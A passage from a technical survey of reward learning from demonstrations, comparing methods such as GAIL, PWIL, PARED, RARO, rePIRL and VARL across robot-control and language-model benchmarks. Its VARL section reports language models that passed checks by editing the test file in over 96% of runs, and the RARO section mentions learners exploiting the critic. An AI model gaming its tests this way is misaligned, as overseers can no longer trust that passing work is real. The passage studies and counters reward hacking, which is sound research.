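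The extrapolation tests for T-REX and D-REX would probably miss this kind of failure, because they used runs from agents trained on the true reward, not the learned one. The tests compared the two rewards on runs better than any demonstration. On Pong, T-REX's reward came to favour long games that neither side clearly won. *TROFI* (2025) uses a T-REX reward to label a fixed dataset for offline training, which should give the learner less chance to find behaviour that the reward overrates.

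How well T-REX extrapolates also depends on the task. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) varied the quality of the demonstrations and found that T-REX did exceptionally well on HalfCheetah. On most of the other tasks, the paper's own method tended to do better as the demonstrations got worse.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) proved that better demonstrations don't always solve the problem. They constructed datasets in which a mixture of the demonstrators comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour, yet a reward fitted to the rankings still scores the optimal policy below another policy by a fixed amount. A ranking also can't help when two demonstrators are equally good at different parts of a task. Their alternative method requires someone to supply a correct upper limit on how far each demonstrator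 falls short of optimal behaviour, and it keeps only the rewards consistent with every limit.

Ratings can also give more information than a ranking. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) train a reward on labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Two runs can share a label, so the person doesn't have to rank one above the other when they seem equally good. In simulated robot tasks, the method matched or beat earlier methods based on ratings and pairwise preferences.

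## Same-code comparisons in simulated control tasks

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers who proposed one of the methods being compared also chose the code, the demonstrations and the optimiser. Some researchers have instead implemented several existing methods in one program and given them the same data. The results still differ on which method is best, partly because a shared program can suit some methods better than others.

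### Six rewards on one optimiser

Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank published a comparison of this kind in 2023, reimplementing six ways of building a reward and using cloning as a baseline. Three were GAIL, RED (which rewards behaviour inside the region the demonstrations cover) and DRIL (which rewards actions on which several clones agree). The other three, GMMIL, PWIL and AdRIL, compare the learner with the demonstrations without training a discriminator network.

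Generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL) uses a kernel, a fixed function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. The reward for a pair is its average similarity to the demonstrations minus its average similarity to the learner's behaviour. In the example with three answers, if the kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the reward is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for C. A discriminator's logit ranks the answers in the same order. With continuous states, the kernel also gives partial credit for near matches.

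Primal Wasserstein imitation learning (PWIL) matches each of the learner's steps with the closest demonstrated state-action pairs that earlier steps in the episode have not used up. The reward falls exponentially with the distance. With both scale settings at 1, the reward is 1 at a scaled distance of 0, 0.37 at 1 and 0.05 at 3. The learner can't keep collecting high rewards by staying near one demonstrated state, because it soon uses up the nearby pairs.

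Adversarial reward-moment imitation learning (AdRIL) sets the reward for each stored step according to where it came from. With five demonstrations, every demonstrated step gets 1/5 = 0.2. Steps from the current learner get 0, and steps from earlier versions of the learner get a small negative reward. If the program has stored 50 of the learner's runs by the fourth round, that penalty is 1/(4 × 50) = 0.005. SQIL gives all the learner's steps 0, which can make a policy collapse if training goes on too long.

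All six methods used absorbing states and trained for one million steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with an entropy bonus. The demonstrations were 5, 10 or 25 complete runs from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour. The table gives true scores for 5, 10 and 25 demonstrations, in that order. Each score is an interquartile mean (IQM) over ten seeds, which is the average after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the scores.

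| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 588 / 2,179 / 4,698 | 52 / 184 / 5,551 | 701 / 1,139 / 3,272 | 909 / 4,688 / 4,956 |
| GAIL | 5,439 / 5,368 / 5,558 | 11,239 / 11,571 / 11,392 | 3,518 / 3,581 / 3,468 | 5,110 / 5,042 / 5,056 |
| PWIL | 3,168 / 5,133 / 5,040 | 10,776 / 10,591 / 10,786 | 3,530 / 3,559 / 3,418 | 3,679 / 4,185 / 3,855 |
| AdRIL | 1,192 / 116 / 5,246 | 37 / 5,957 / 11,244 | 3,584 / 3,594 / 3,580 | 169 / 2,267 / 4,963 |
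| GMMIL | 575 / 590 / −8 | 300 / 448 / 620 | 820 / 1,325 / 855 | 60 / 236 / 13 |
| RED | −91 / 6 / 284 | −112 / 979 / −63 | 2,501 / 323 / 324 | 1,052 / 217 / 246 |
| DRIL | −89 / −319 / 1,078 | −63 / −118 / −60 | 367 / 38 / 9 | −21 / −12 / −30 |

GAIL did about as well with five demonstrations as with 25. PWIL stayed close to GAIL on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but its score on Ant with five demonstrations was lower and much less certain, at 3,168 ± 1,286 compared with GAIL's 5,439 ± 254. Cloning gained the most from extra data. On Ant, its score rose from 11% of GAIL's with five demonstrations to 41% with ten and 85% with 25, and on Walker2D it ended up well ahead of PWIL.

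On HalfCheetah, GAIL scored 11,239 with five demonstrations and cloning scored 52. Episodes there always have the same length, so episode endings can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that GAIL's learner practiced for a million steps, while cloning involved no practice.

SAC trained on the true reward for three million steps beat every imitation method on HalfCheetah, with a score of 13,995, and on Walker2D, with 5,904. On Hopper it reached only 2,087, well below GAIL.

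### How the tuning affected the ranking

The researchers tested up to 30 settings of each method for each number of demonstrations. A search program chose each new setting based on earlier results, and the researchers kept the one with the highest true reward on its worst task. They used that setting for all four robots. Every method got the same amount of tuning, but someone who has only demonstrations could not repeat the procedure because it requires the true reward. Hussenot and colleagues had already shown that scores can drop when users must choose settings without it.

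The search spaces also differed in quality. GAIL's drew on many of the options that Orsini and colleagues had tested with over half a million agents, so its thirty trials were more likely to find good settings than thirty trials in an unexplored space. The options included three ways of converting D into a reward, several regularisers, and two components of AIRL, so the row labelled GAIL represents the best of a family of methods. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank attribute GAIL's strength to the amount of earlier research on it.

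AdRIL's row also covers two methods, because its search space included SQIL's reward. The search selected that reward for five demonstrations and AdRIL's own reward for ten and 25, updated every 12,500 and 25,000 steps respectively. This may be why AdRIL scored worse on Ant with ten demonstrations than with five. The settings changed along with the amount of data, so the three scores don't show the effect of data alone. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank warn that a poor choice of update frequency can make AdRIL's policy collapse.

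Luck may also have affected the results, because the search seems to have judged each setting by a single run per task. The paper reports 2,880 trained agents. One run for each combination of six methods, three amounts of data, four tasks and 30 settings accounts for 2,160 of them, and the final ten seeds account for the other 720. A single run is a weak test of an unstable method like AdRIL, which scored 2,267 ± 2,122 on Walker2D with ten demonstrations.

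Cloning may have done worse than it should have. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, a clone with weight decay nearly matched the demonstrator after training on one complete run, whereas the clones here did badly with five. The demonstrators were different, so the results don't contradict each other. But a setting chosen for the worst of four tasks can be poor for the other three, as Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank acknowledge. Tuning cloning separately for each task would have taken little computation and shown how much of the gap was due to the setting.

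The comparison also includes no ranking-based method, such as D-REX, and no reward based on a clone's log-likelihood, such as CSIL's. DRIL uses clones, but its reward depends on how much they agree, not on an action's likelihood. The results therefore can't show how D-REX or CSIL would have done with the same data and optimiser.

### Methods that failed with the shared optimiser

Three methods, DRIL, GMMIL and RED, worked with their original on-policy optimisers but failed with SAC. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank tried extra regularisation, and versions of DRIL and RED that kept updating the reward during training, but neither helped. They suspect a fundamental problem with moving these methods off-policy but did not find the cause.

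The new version of GMMIL also compared each stored step with a random batch of demonstrations each time, because comparing every step with every demonstration takes too long when the optimiser updates constantly. The random batches make the reward noisier, which might have contributed to the failure.

The learner's own reward rose during training in failed runs, just as it would in a successful one, and the learner's estimates of future reward did not reveal the failures either. A user without access to the true reward could have mistaken these failures for successes.

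Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank had reached nearly the opposite result in the first version of the same paper, from 2021. That version used PPO, and GMMIL did best overall among the reward methods while GAIL did poorly. The table gives average true scores over five seeds.

| Source of behaviour | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
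| PPO on the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| RED | 403 | −1,374 | 641 | 548 |
| DRIL | 414 | −1,416 | 762 | 591 |

The two versions differ in more than the optimiser. In 2021, the researchers used another physics simulator, kept only every 20th step of the demonstrations, allowed 20 trials per method and left out absorbing states. They also gave GAIL only the logit reward and removed the cloning loss from DRIL. The reversal shows how much a ranking can depend on choices that have little to do with the reward, but with so many differences it doesn't prove that PPO favours GMMIL.

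PPO probably limited every method on Walker2D, where it reached only half the demonstrations' score even with the true reward. Cloning, which doesn't need reinforcement learning, had the highest score of any imitation method on Ant and HalfCheetah.

The 2021 version also tested whether GMMIL needs the part of its reward that compares the learner with its own behaviour. The search could switch this part off, and did so on two of the four tasks. The remaining reward measures only similarity to the demonstrations, so it doesn't change as the learner improves. Whether a reward needs updating may depend on the task.

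The methods also differ greatly in training time and memory use. A million steps on Hopper took about 44 minutes with GAIL and 59 minutes with GMMIL, whereas cloning trained in 18 seconds. GMMIL used 14.5 gigabytes of memory, about 25 times as much as GAIL.

### A benchmark with fixed-length episodes

In *imitation*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) present an open-source library of the same name, with seven algorithms for learning from demonstrations or comparisons. They wanted to give researchers reliable baselines, because a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Their benchmark uses five simulated robots, and its episodes never end early.

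Absorbing states remove the bias that episode endings cause, but the documentation for the imitation library argues that this isn't enough. Ending an episode when the robot falls still gives the program information about the task. On some common tasks, a method then only has to learn whether the reward should be positive or negative. Correcting the bias lets every method use this information equally well, but doesn't remove it. By default, the library therefore blocks GAIL, AIRL and its preference-based method from training on tasks with variable-length episodes.

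The current scores, in imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, come from ten runs per task. A random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.844 | 0.923 | 1.003 | 0.935 | 0.956 | 0.932 | 0.941 |
| GAIL | 0.995 | 0.963 | 0.935 | 0.845 | 0.959 | 0.939 | 0.957 |
| AIRL | 0.981 | 0.627 | 0.921 | 0.970 | 0.461 | 0.792 | 0.918 |
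| DAgger | 0.957 | 1.017 | 1.011 | 0.988 | 1.002 | 0.995 | 1.004 |

GAIL and behavioral cloning are practically tied. GAIL did better on three robots and cloning on two, and their interquartile means (IQMs) differ by only 0.016. The published 95% interval for GAIL's IQM, 0.965 to 0.970, does not contain the IQM itself, which is another reason to give small differences little weight. DAgger did best, but it could ask the demonstrator for the right action in states the learner reached.

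The IQM makes AIRL look better than it was. Much of its poor performance on HalfCheetah and Walker falls in the lowest quarter of scores, which the IQM discards. AIRL's IQM is therefore 0.918, close to cloning's, although its plain mean is 0.792. Those failures matter to someone choosing a method for a new robot.

The tasks on which AIRL does poorly have also changed since 2022. The AIRL scores that Gleave and colleagues reported work out at 0.09 on Ant and 0.99 on HalfCheetah, whereas the current figures are 0.98 and 0.63. The task versions and demonstrators also changed, so the cause is unclear, but a single AIRL result on one robot is evidently a poor guide to the method. Cloning results vary between reruns too. In a discussion of *Document running the entire benchmarking suite*, a proposed addition to the imitation library, a contributor reported that rerunning the cloning benchmark on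 Ant gave 1,794 instead of the published 1,953. That difference of 159 points is nearly as large as GAIL's earlier lead over cloning on the task, which was 173 points.

### Why cloning caught up

The library's benchmark apparently used 104 complete demonstrations per task. The results file for the 2022 AIRL runs lists 104 demonstrator runs and sets no limit on how many to use, and imitation loads every demonstration by default. For two of the current tasks, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's published datasets, *ppo-seals-Hopper-v1* and *ppo-seals-HalfCheetah-v1*, also contain 104 runs each.

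The 104 runs are about four times the largest number Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank tried. If each run lasts 1,000 steps, they contain 104,000 state-action pairs, 520 times the 200 pairs in the thinned experiments where GAIL first clearly beat cloning. This many demonstrations cover many of the small deviations a clone is likely to make, so the clone has examples of how to continue from them. With 25 demonstrations, cloning was already approaching GAIL on three of four tasks.

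Fixed-length episodes could also help cloning. A robot that falls can keep collecting true reward if it gets up again, and GAIL gains nothing from a reward that happens to favour survival. But this can't be the whole explanation, because HalfCheetah has fixed-length episodes in both comparisons. On that task, cloning reached 49% of GAIL's score with 25 demonstrations in one comparison and about 96% in the other, the library's benchmark.

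The demonstrators may also have affected the results. By the available scores, GAIL nearly matched its demonstrator on HalfCheetah in both comparisons, but it earned about 1,600 in the library's benchmark and over 11,000 with the D4RL data. The library's robot was therefore learning to run much more slowly, which may be easier to copy. Training cloning and GAIL on 5, 25 and 104 runs from the same demonstrator would separate the effect of the number of runs from the effect of how hard they are to copy.

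Reward methods also trained with far more environment interaction than cloning. The 2022 AIRL runs used PPO for 10 million steps on each task. The benchmark gives little reason to add that interaction when 104 good demonstrations are available, but Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's results suggest that it is worthwhile with five or ten.

The library could support a broader comparison than its published benchmark, which omits two of the library's methods. One learns a reward from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, and the other rewards behaviour in regions where demonstrations are dense. In *Add scripts and configs for hyperparameter tuning*, the developer taufeeque9 (2023) supplied settings for cloning, DAgger, GAIL and AIRL, chosen by average true reward, and noted that the comparison-based method still needed tuning.

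### Inserting pegs with two arms

Walking robots repeat similar movements and can often tolerate small errors. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* used a task with less room for error, in which two simulated arms carry a part with four holes and fit it over four pegs with about 1 mm to spare. A scripted controller produced up to 200 demonstrations. GAIL was the only method that learned a reward, so the study mainly tests whether GAIL has any advantage over better forms of cloning.

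Implicit behavioural cloning (IBC) scores possible actions and picks the best one. The Action Chunking Transformer (ACT) predicts several actions at once from a short history. Diffusion Policy does the same by starting with random numbers and gradually refining them into a sequence of actions. The comparison also included ordinary behavioural cloning and DAgger.

The researchers tested every method with no noise, low noise and high noise. In the high-noise version, the program multiplied the observations and commands by random factors between 0.7 and 1.3, and also shifted and rotated them. The noise affected the demonstrations as well as the robot. The scores are standardised, so 0 is the average over all methods' test runs and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The last column, which has its own scale, gives results after the researchers raised or lowered the settings by 15%.

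| Method | No noise, 50 demonstrations | High noise, 50 | No noise, 200 | High noise, 200 | Altered settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.36 | −2.43 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.35 |
| IBC | 0.39 | −3.14 | 0.40 | −2.46 | 0.25 |
| ACT | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| GAIL | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −1.35 |
| Demonstrator | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

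Without noise, all the methods performed similarly. High noise badly hurt ordinary cloning and IBC but barely affected GAIL, so a comparison with only those two baselines would have seemed to favour learning a reward. ACT and Diffusion Policy, which use no reward or practice, were just as robust. DAgger scored 0.39 under high noise, with help from the scripted controller.

Predicting several actions from a history of observations probably explains much of this robustness, since ordinary cloning also did better in the noisy versions when given both features. This fits Simchowitz and colleagues' proof that committing to several actions at once can prevent errors from growing exponentially. When a reward method beats a clone that predicts one action at a time, the next comparison should be with a clone that predicts several.

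GAIL's results depended heavily on its settings: changing them by 15% lowered its score to −1.35, while every other method stayed close to the demonstrator. GAIL also needed 128,000 practice episodes per policy, which took about two days, compared with a few hours or less for the others. The researchers suggest that longer training might make it less sensitive to its settings. They had tuned all settings using the true reward, on the version without noise and with 200 demonstrations. Someone without that reward would be more likely to choose poor settings for GAIL.

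The study also used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each method's state-action pairs were from the demonstrator's. With 200 demonstrations and no noise, Diffusion Policy, GAIL and cloning earned the highest rewards but were the furthest from the demonstrator. Hussenot and colleagues had found that a similar distance, measured on states, was useful for choosing settings. The two findings are compatible because a distance can detect outright failure even if it cannot rank policies that all insert the part successfully.

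### Which conditions the comparisons met

Two newer experiments are narrower, and neither compares all four families of reward. Chirra and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of converting a discriminator's output into a reward on the same tasks. Scherer and colleagues (2026) compared a log-ratio reward with a sparse reward for success, starting both from the same cloned policy.

The table covers the broader comparisons. It omits the starting policy because none of them describes starting a reward method from a clone.

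| Condition | Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2021 | Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2023 | *imitation* benchmark | Bimanual comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same access to practice and advice | reward methods only | reward methods only | GAIL and AIRL only; DAgger had advice | no; GAIL practised and DAgger had advice |
| Same demonstrations | yes, thinned | yes, complete | apparently, 104 complete runs | yes, except DAgger |
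| Same optimiser for the rewards | yes, PPO | yes, SAC, but three methods failed | probably, PPO | only one reward method |
| Equal tuning budget | yes, 20 trials | yes, 30 trials | unclear | unclear |
| Tuning without the true reward | no | no | no | no |
| Episode endings | no absorbing states | absorbing states | fixed length | no correction described |
| Final measure | final score, 5 seeds | final score, 10 seeds | mean and IQM, 10 runs | best of 10 checkpoints, 10 policies |
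| Ranking-based reward included | no | no | no | no |
| Log-likelihood reward included | no | no | no | no |

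## Comparisons on language models

A language model can practise on any prompt without a simulator, but judging its answers is harder. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but researchers usually have another model choose the better of two answers when the task is giving advice or writing poetry. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 trained language models on rewards learned from demonstrations and compared the results with SFT and other methods.

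### PARED: a discriminator with eight inputs

In PARED, the method of Wiliński and colleagues, the discriminator receives only eight features of each answer. These are the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the shares of the answer that belong to five automatically extracted topics, and the answer's length in tokens divided by 2,048. A logistic model uses the eight features, their squares and the product of each pair, 44 terms in all, to output D, and the reward is ln D. Throughout training, the program refits the weights, half on the original data and half on the learner's recent answers and the matching demonstrations.

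GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations by answering 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child. One policy served both audiences, but each audience had its own discriminator, so a feature could have more weight for children than for adults.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won against the original chat model, leaving out ties. The "judge scores" row is the control that optimises the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly.

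| Method | Qwen, from chat model | Qwen, from clone | Gemma, from chat model | Gemma, from clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | – | 50.1 | – |
| DPO | 46.9 | 82.0 | 47.1 | 54.2 |
| Judge scores | 72.4 | 73.8 | 68.4 | 75.9 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 | 51.7 | 61.8 |

PARED has the best result on Qwen, but only when it starts from the clone. On Gemma, using the judge scores alone as the reward works better from both starting points. SFT left Gemma level with its own chat model on the judge's scores, so the demonstrations apparently contained little that the judge would score above what Gemma could already do. If so, rewarding resemblance to them could add little, whereas the judge scores could still improve the model. DPO was also at a disadvantage on Gemma, because the rejected answers in its training pairs came from Qwen.

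How ties are counted can change the order of close results. With Qwen's chat model as the starting point, the control leads PARED by 0.3 points, but PARED leads 66.8% to 65.6% if each tie counts as half a win.

On a second set of prompts, with demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED started from Qwen's chat model won 71.7% and SFT won 56.1%. SFT had done better than PARED on the first set. The second experiment had no judge-score control, so the judge scores could again explain PARED's lead.

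### How the answers grew to 1,480 tokens

Wiliński and colleagues also tried fitting the discriminator once and freezing it. The learner started from the Qwen clone, and its average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The final policy had a 58.1% win rate against the chat model, far below the clone's 79.0%.

The cause was the adult discriminator's weights on length (2.57) and squared length (2.75). Ignoring the products of length with other features, stretching an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds 2.36 to the logit, which multiplies the odds it gives to the answer being a demonstration by more than ten. By the end of training, the discriminator scored a randomly chosen answer from the learner above a randomly chosen demonstration about 92% of the time.

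Refitting trained the discriminator on the longer answers as they appeared, so it could stop rewarding them. Average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the policy's win rate was 85.8%.

Removing length from the inputs also prevented the problem. Starting from the clone, the policy won 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with a refitted one. Starting from the chat model, it won 83.2% and 84.6%, compared with 72.1% for the refitted version that included length. Wiliński and colleagues judged the two versions in separate batches, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points. Including or removing one feature therefore mattered more than choosing between PARED, SFT and judge scores. Someone with only demonstrations could not have used a judge to decide which features to include.

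### Weak points in the PARED experiments

PARED's gain over SFT doesn't seem to come from closer imitation. When training started from the Qwen clone, the discriminator could hardly distinguish the clone's answers from the demonstrations. During training, the learner's answers moved away from the demonstrations, with a measure of the distance between their features rising from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while its win rate improved. Its answers also became about 95 tokens longer, and Wiliński and colleagues did not correct the win rates for length.

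The methods also used very different amounts of computation. PARED and the judge-score control each trained on about 80,000 fresh answers. DPO made one pass over 4,000 pairs with saved answers, and SFT made one pass over the demonstrations. The lead over DPO after SFT, 85.8% to 82.0%, might shrink if DPO also trained on fresh answers.

All the demonstrations came from language models, and a single model judged the results. The confidence intervals account only for the uncertainty from using a limited number of test prompts. Wiliński and colleagues trained each policy with one random seed, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

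### Learning who wrote the text

A discriminator trained on text can pick up irrelevant cues from the demonstrator's habits, such as a favourite opening phrase, so it may learn who wrote an answer instead of how good it is. Wiliński and colleagues measured part of this effect by training discriminators to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by another model, GPT-OSS-20B. The AUC was 0.875. AUC is the probability that a random demonstration scores higher than a random answer from the other group, so 0.5 is chance. When GPT-5.1 wrote both groups, one with the demonstrators' instructions and one with neutral instructions, the AUC fell to 0.676. Much of the discriminator's success therefore depended on differences between the two models, though some of those are probably differences in quality. When the researchers used the discriminator to pick the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B,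 its choice beat a random one in only 58.2% of comparisons.

In 2024, Sun and van der Schaar proposed Inverse-RLignment as a way around this problem. As Wiliński and colleagues describe it, the discriminator learns to separate the SFT model's answers, which replace the demonstrations as positive examples, from the same model's answers before SFT. Because both sets of answers come from nearly the same network, fewer of their differences are due to authorship and more reflect what SFT taught the model.

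*Self-Rewarding PPO* computes its reward directly, as the log of the SFT model's probability for an answer divided by the original model's. The disadvantage is that this reward inherits the SFT model's mistakes. The same log ratio is the logit of an ideal classifier that separates the SFT model's answers from the original model's, and in *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar estimate it by training a classifier. They froze the classifier and used it to choose among the SFT model's answers, leaving repeated training of the policy and classifier to later work.

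### R-AIRL: labels from matching answers

R-AIRL changes the labels instead. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations that include the reasoning behind each answer. When the learner's final answer matches the demonstrated one, its attempt joins the demonstrations as a positive example. Attempts with a different answer are negative examples, as are demonstrations that the researchers deliberately corrupted, for instance by changing a plus sign to a minus. Both groups now contain text by the learner and text by the demonstrator, so authorship predicts the label much less reliably.

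The discriminator can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the end of the attempt, and its logit is the reward. The learner trains with GRPO, which, like RLOO, compares several attempts at the same prompt. The table gives percent accuracy for SFT, R-AIRL with one score at the end, and reinforcement learning with a program that checks the final answer, in that order.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
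|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 70.1 / 85.8 / 89.0 | 66.6 / 80.6 / 83.3 | 76.6 / 90.4 / 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, mixed subjects | 48.1 / 48.5 / 53.5 | 47.2 / 43.3 / 48.4 | 53.9 / 55.6 / 57.1 |
| MedReason, medicine | 65.4 / 67.1 / 69.2 | 79.5 / 77.6 / 82.8 | 67.4 / 68.9 / 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine cases, but only the gains on GSM8K are clearly larger than the uncertainty. Scoring every token was less stable, and on GSM8K it left Qwen2.5-7B at 38.4%, far below SFT.

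Fanconi and colleagues say R-AIRL needs no verifier (a program that checks answers). But if the demonstrated answer is correct, testing whether the learner's answer matches it is the same as checking the answer. In a test on GSM8K with a smaller Qwen model, accuracy was 56% with labels based on this match and 31% without them. Using the answer check directly as the reward beat R-AIRL in all nine cases. The SFT baseline had the same demonstrations but did not use answer matching. A fairer baseline would sample the model's own attempts, keep those that match the demonstrated answer, and train the model to imitate them.

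### RARO: a critic that compares two answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the classifier with a critic that reasons in words. The critic reads a question with the demonstrator's answer and the learner's answer, then either picks one as the demonstration or declares a tie. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice, and the learner receives 1 when the critic picks the wrong answer. The same language model plays both roles.

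Ties keep the reward steady once the learner catches up. With the best settings tried on mathematics, a tie gave the critic a reward of 0.55 and the learner 0.6. A critic that can only guess averages 0.5, so it gets more by declaring a tie. The learner then receives 0.6 every time instead of 0 or 1 at random.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks: Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24; DeepMath, which contains harder mathematics problems; and poetry writing. The table gives percent accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath. For poetry, it gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's. The likelihood row gives results for a demonstrated-answer reward.

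| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| SFT with added reasoning | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Likelihood | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Answer check | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO beat every method that had no answer check. Its lead over the likelihood reward is harder to interpret, because Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that likelihood rewards matched an answer check on short mathematical answers, while in Cai and colleagues' tests the likelihood reward scored 17 points below the check. The models, problems and settings differed, and Cai and colleagues tried rewards based on log-probability and perplexity, not the average probability of the answer's tokens. On Countdown, the model could solve only 2% of the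 puzzles before training. Cai and colleagues suspect that its reasoning was then too poor for the likelihood to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

RARO's lead also depends on the techniques that keep its training stable. On DeepMath with a 1.5B model, RARO scored 41.3% and the likelihood reward 37.7%. RARO's score fell to 36.9% when the critic was given one answer at a time, and to 35.4% when the critic was no longer trained on the learner's older answers. Without those answers, the learner cycled through a fixed set of strategies for exploiting the critic.

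On mathematics, the critic can check whether the two final answers agree, which is roughly how R-AIRL assigns its labels. Poems have no final answer to compare, so the poetry result is better evidence that a critic can learn to recognize quality from demonstrations alone. However, that result relies on a single judge, and rewards on the poetry task fluctuated during training.

### rePIRL: inverse reinforcement learning with an answer check

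Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, adapted maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward for each token of a model's reasoning. To predict the behaviour that the current reward r implies, rePIRL weights each of the learner's own answers by exp(r) / π, where π is the learner's probability of writing that answer. In the example with three answers, if the current reward equals the demonstrator's log-probabilities, the weights for A, B and C are 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, 0.3 / 0.3 = 1 and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The weighted answers count as 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, which matches the demonstrator, even though the learner itself writes A 20%, B 30% and C 50% of the time.

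Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the demonstrations, four solutions to each of 14,000 mathematics and coding problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent. RLOO here means reinforcement learning with only the answer check as the reward. PRIME is an earlier method that learns token rewards from the same kind of check.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-3B, coding | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, coding |
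|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Cloning | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| RLOO | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| SFT, then RLOO | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

rePIRL has the highest average in every column, but it relies on the answer check in two ways. The check provides most of the learner's reward, with a weight of 1 against 0.05 or 0.1 for the learned part. rePIRL also adds the learner's correct attempts to the demonstrations. Without those attempts, its average on mathematics with the 3B model fell to 31.7%, exactly RLOO's score.

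Wu and colleagues report rePIRL's lead over RLOO in that column as 2.8 points, but their scores give 1.8. The average includes AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, of which rePIRL solved three and RLOO one. That two-problem difference accounts for 1.3 points of the lead. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem instead of using only the most probable one, the lead shrank to 0.7 points. The coding results are stronger, with leads of about four points.

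Cloning made both models worse than they were before training. The demonstrations may have been too hard for small models to imitate, or the settings may have been wrong for cloning. Either way, outperforming the cloned models is weak evidence for the learned reward.

### VARL: demonstrations for style, a verifier for correctness

VARL, from *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), keeps the verifier and multiplies its verdict, 0 or 1, by the discriminator's output, D. A correct answer therefore receives a higher reward if it resembles the demonstrations, and a wrong answer receives zero. If the common reward ln D were used instead of D, a correct answer would receive less than a wrong one, because ln D is negative.

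Multiplying the two rewards also works better than adding them when the verifier has a loophole. Suppose a learner can solve a problem honestly 40% of the time, with D = 0.5 for its attempts, or cheat and always pass, with D = 0.05. Adding the rewards gives honest work an average of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and cheating 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. Multiplying them gives honest work an average of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and cheating only 1 × 0.05 = 0.05.

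Damani and colleagues compared VARL with ordinary reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code, in which the model submits both a solution and the file that tests it, so it can pass by editing the test. After SFT, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's reward with three strengths of KL penalty, and the model cheated more than 96% of the time at every strength. A KL penalty compares probabilities token by token, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the SFT model's usual tokens, so it can incur little penalty. With VARL, the model cheated about 1% of the time and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating.

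On a task of fixing faulty programs, with human-written fixes as demonstrations, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as the human ones. Reinforcement learning on the verifier alone reached similar accuracy but often rewrote the whole program. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. In that experiment, the model learned from the demonstrations what a fix should look like, but not how to find one. RARO did raise accuracy without a verifier, perhaps because its critic reasons before choosing and is shown the demonstrated answer.

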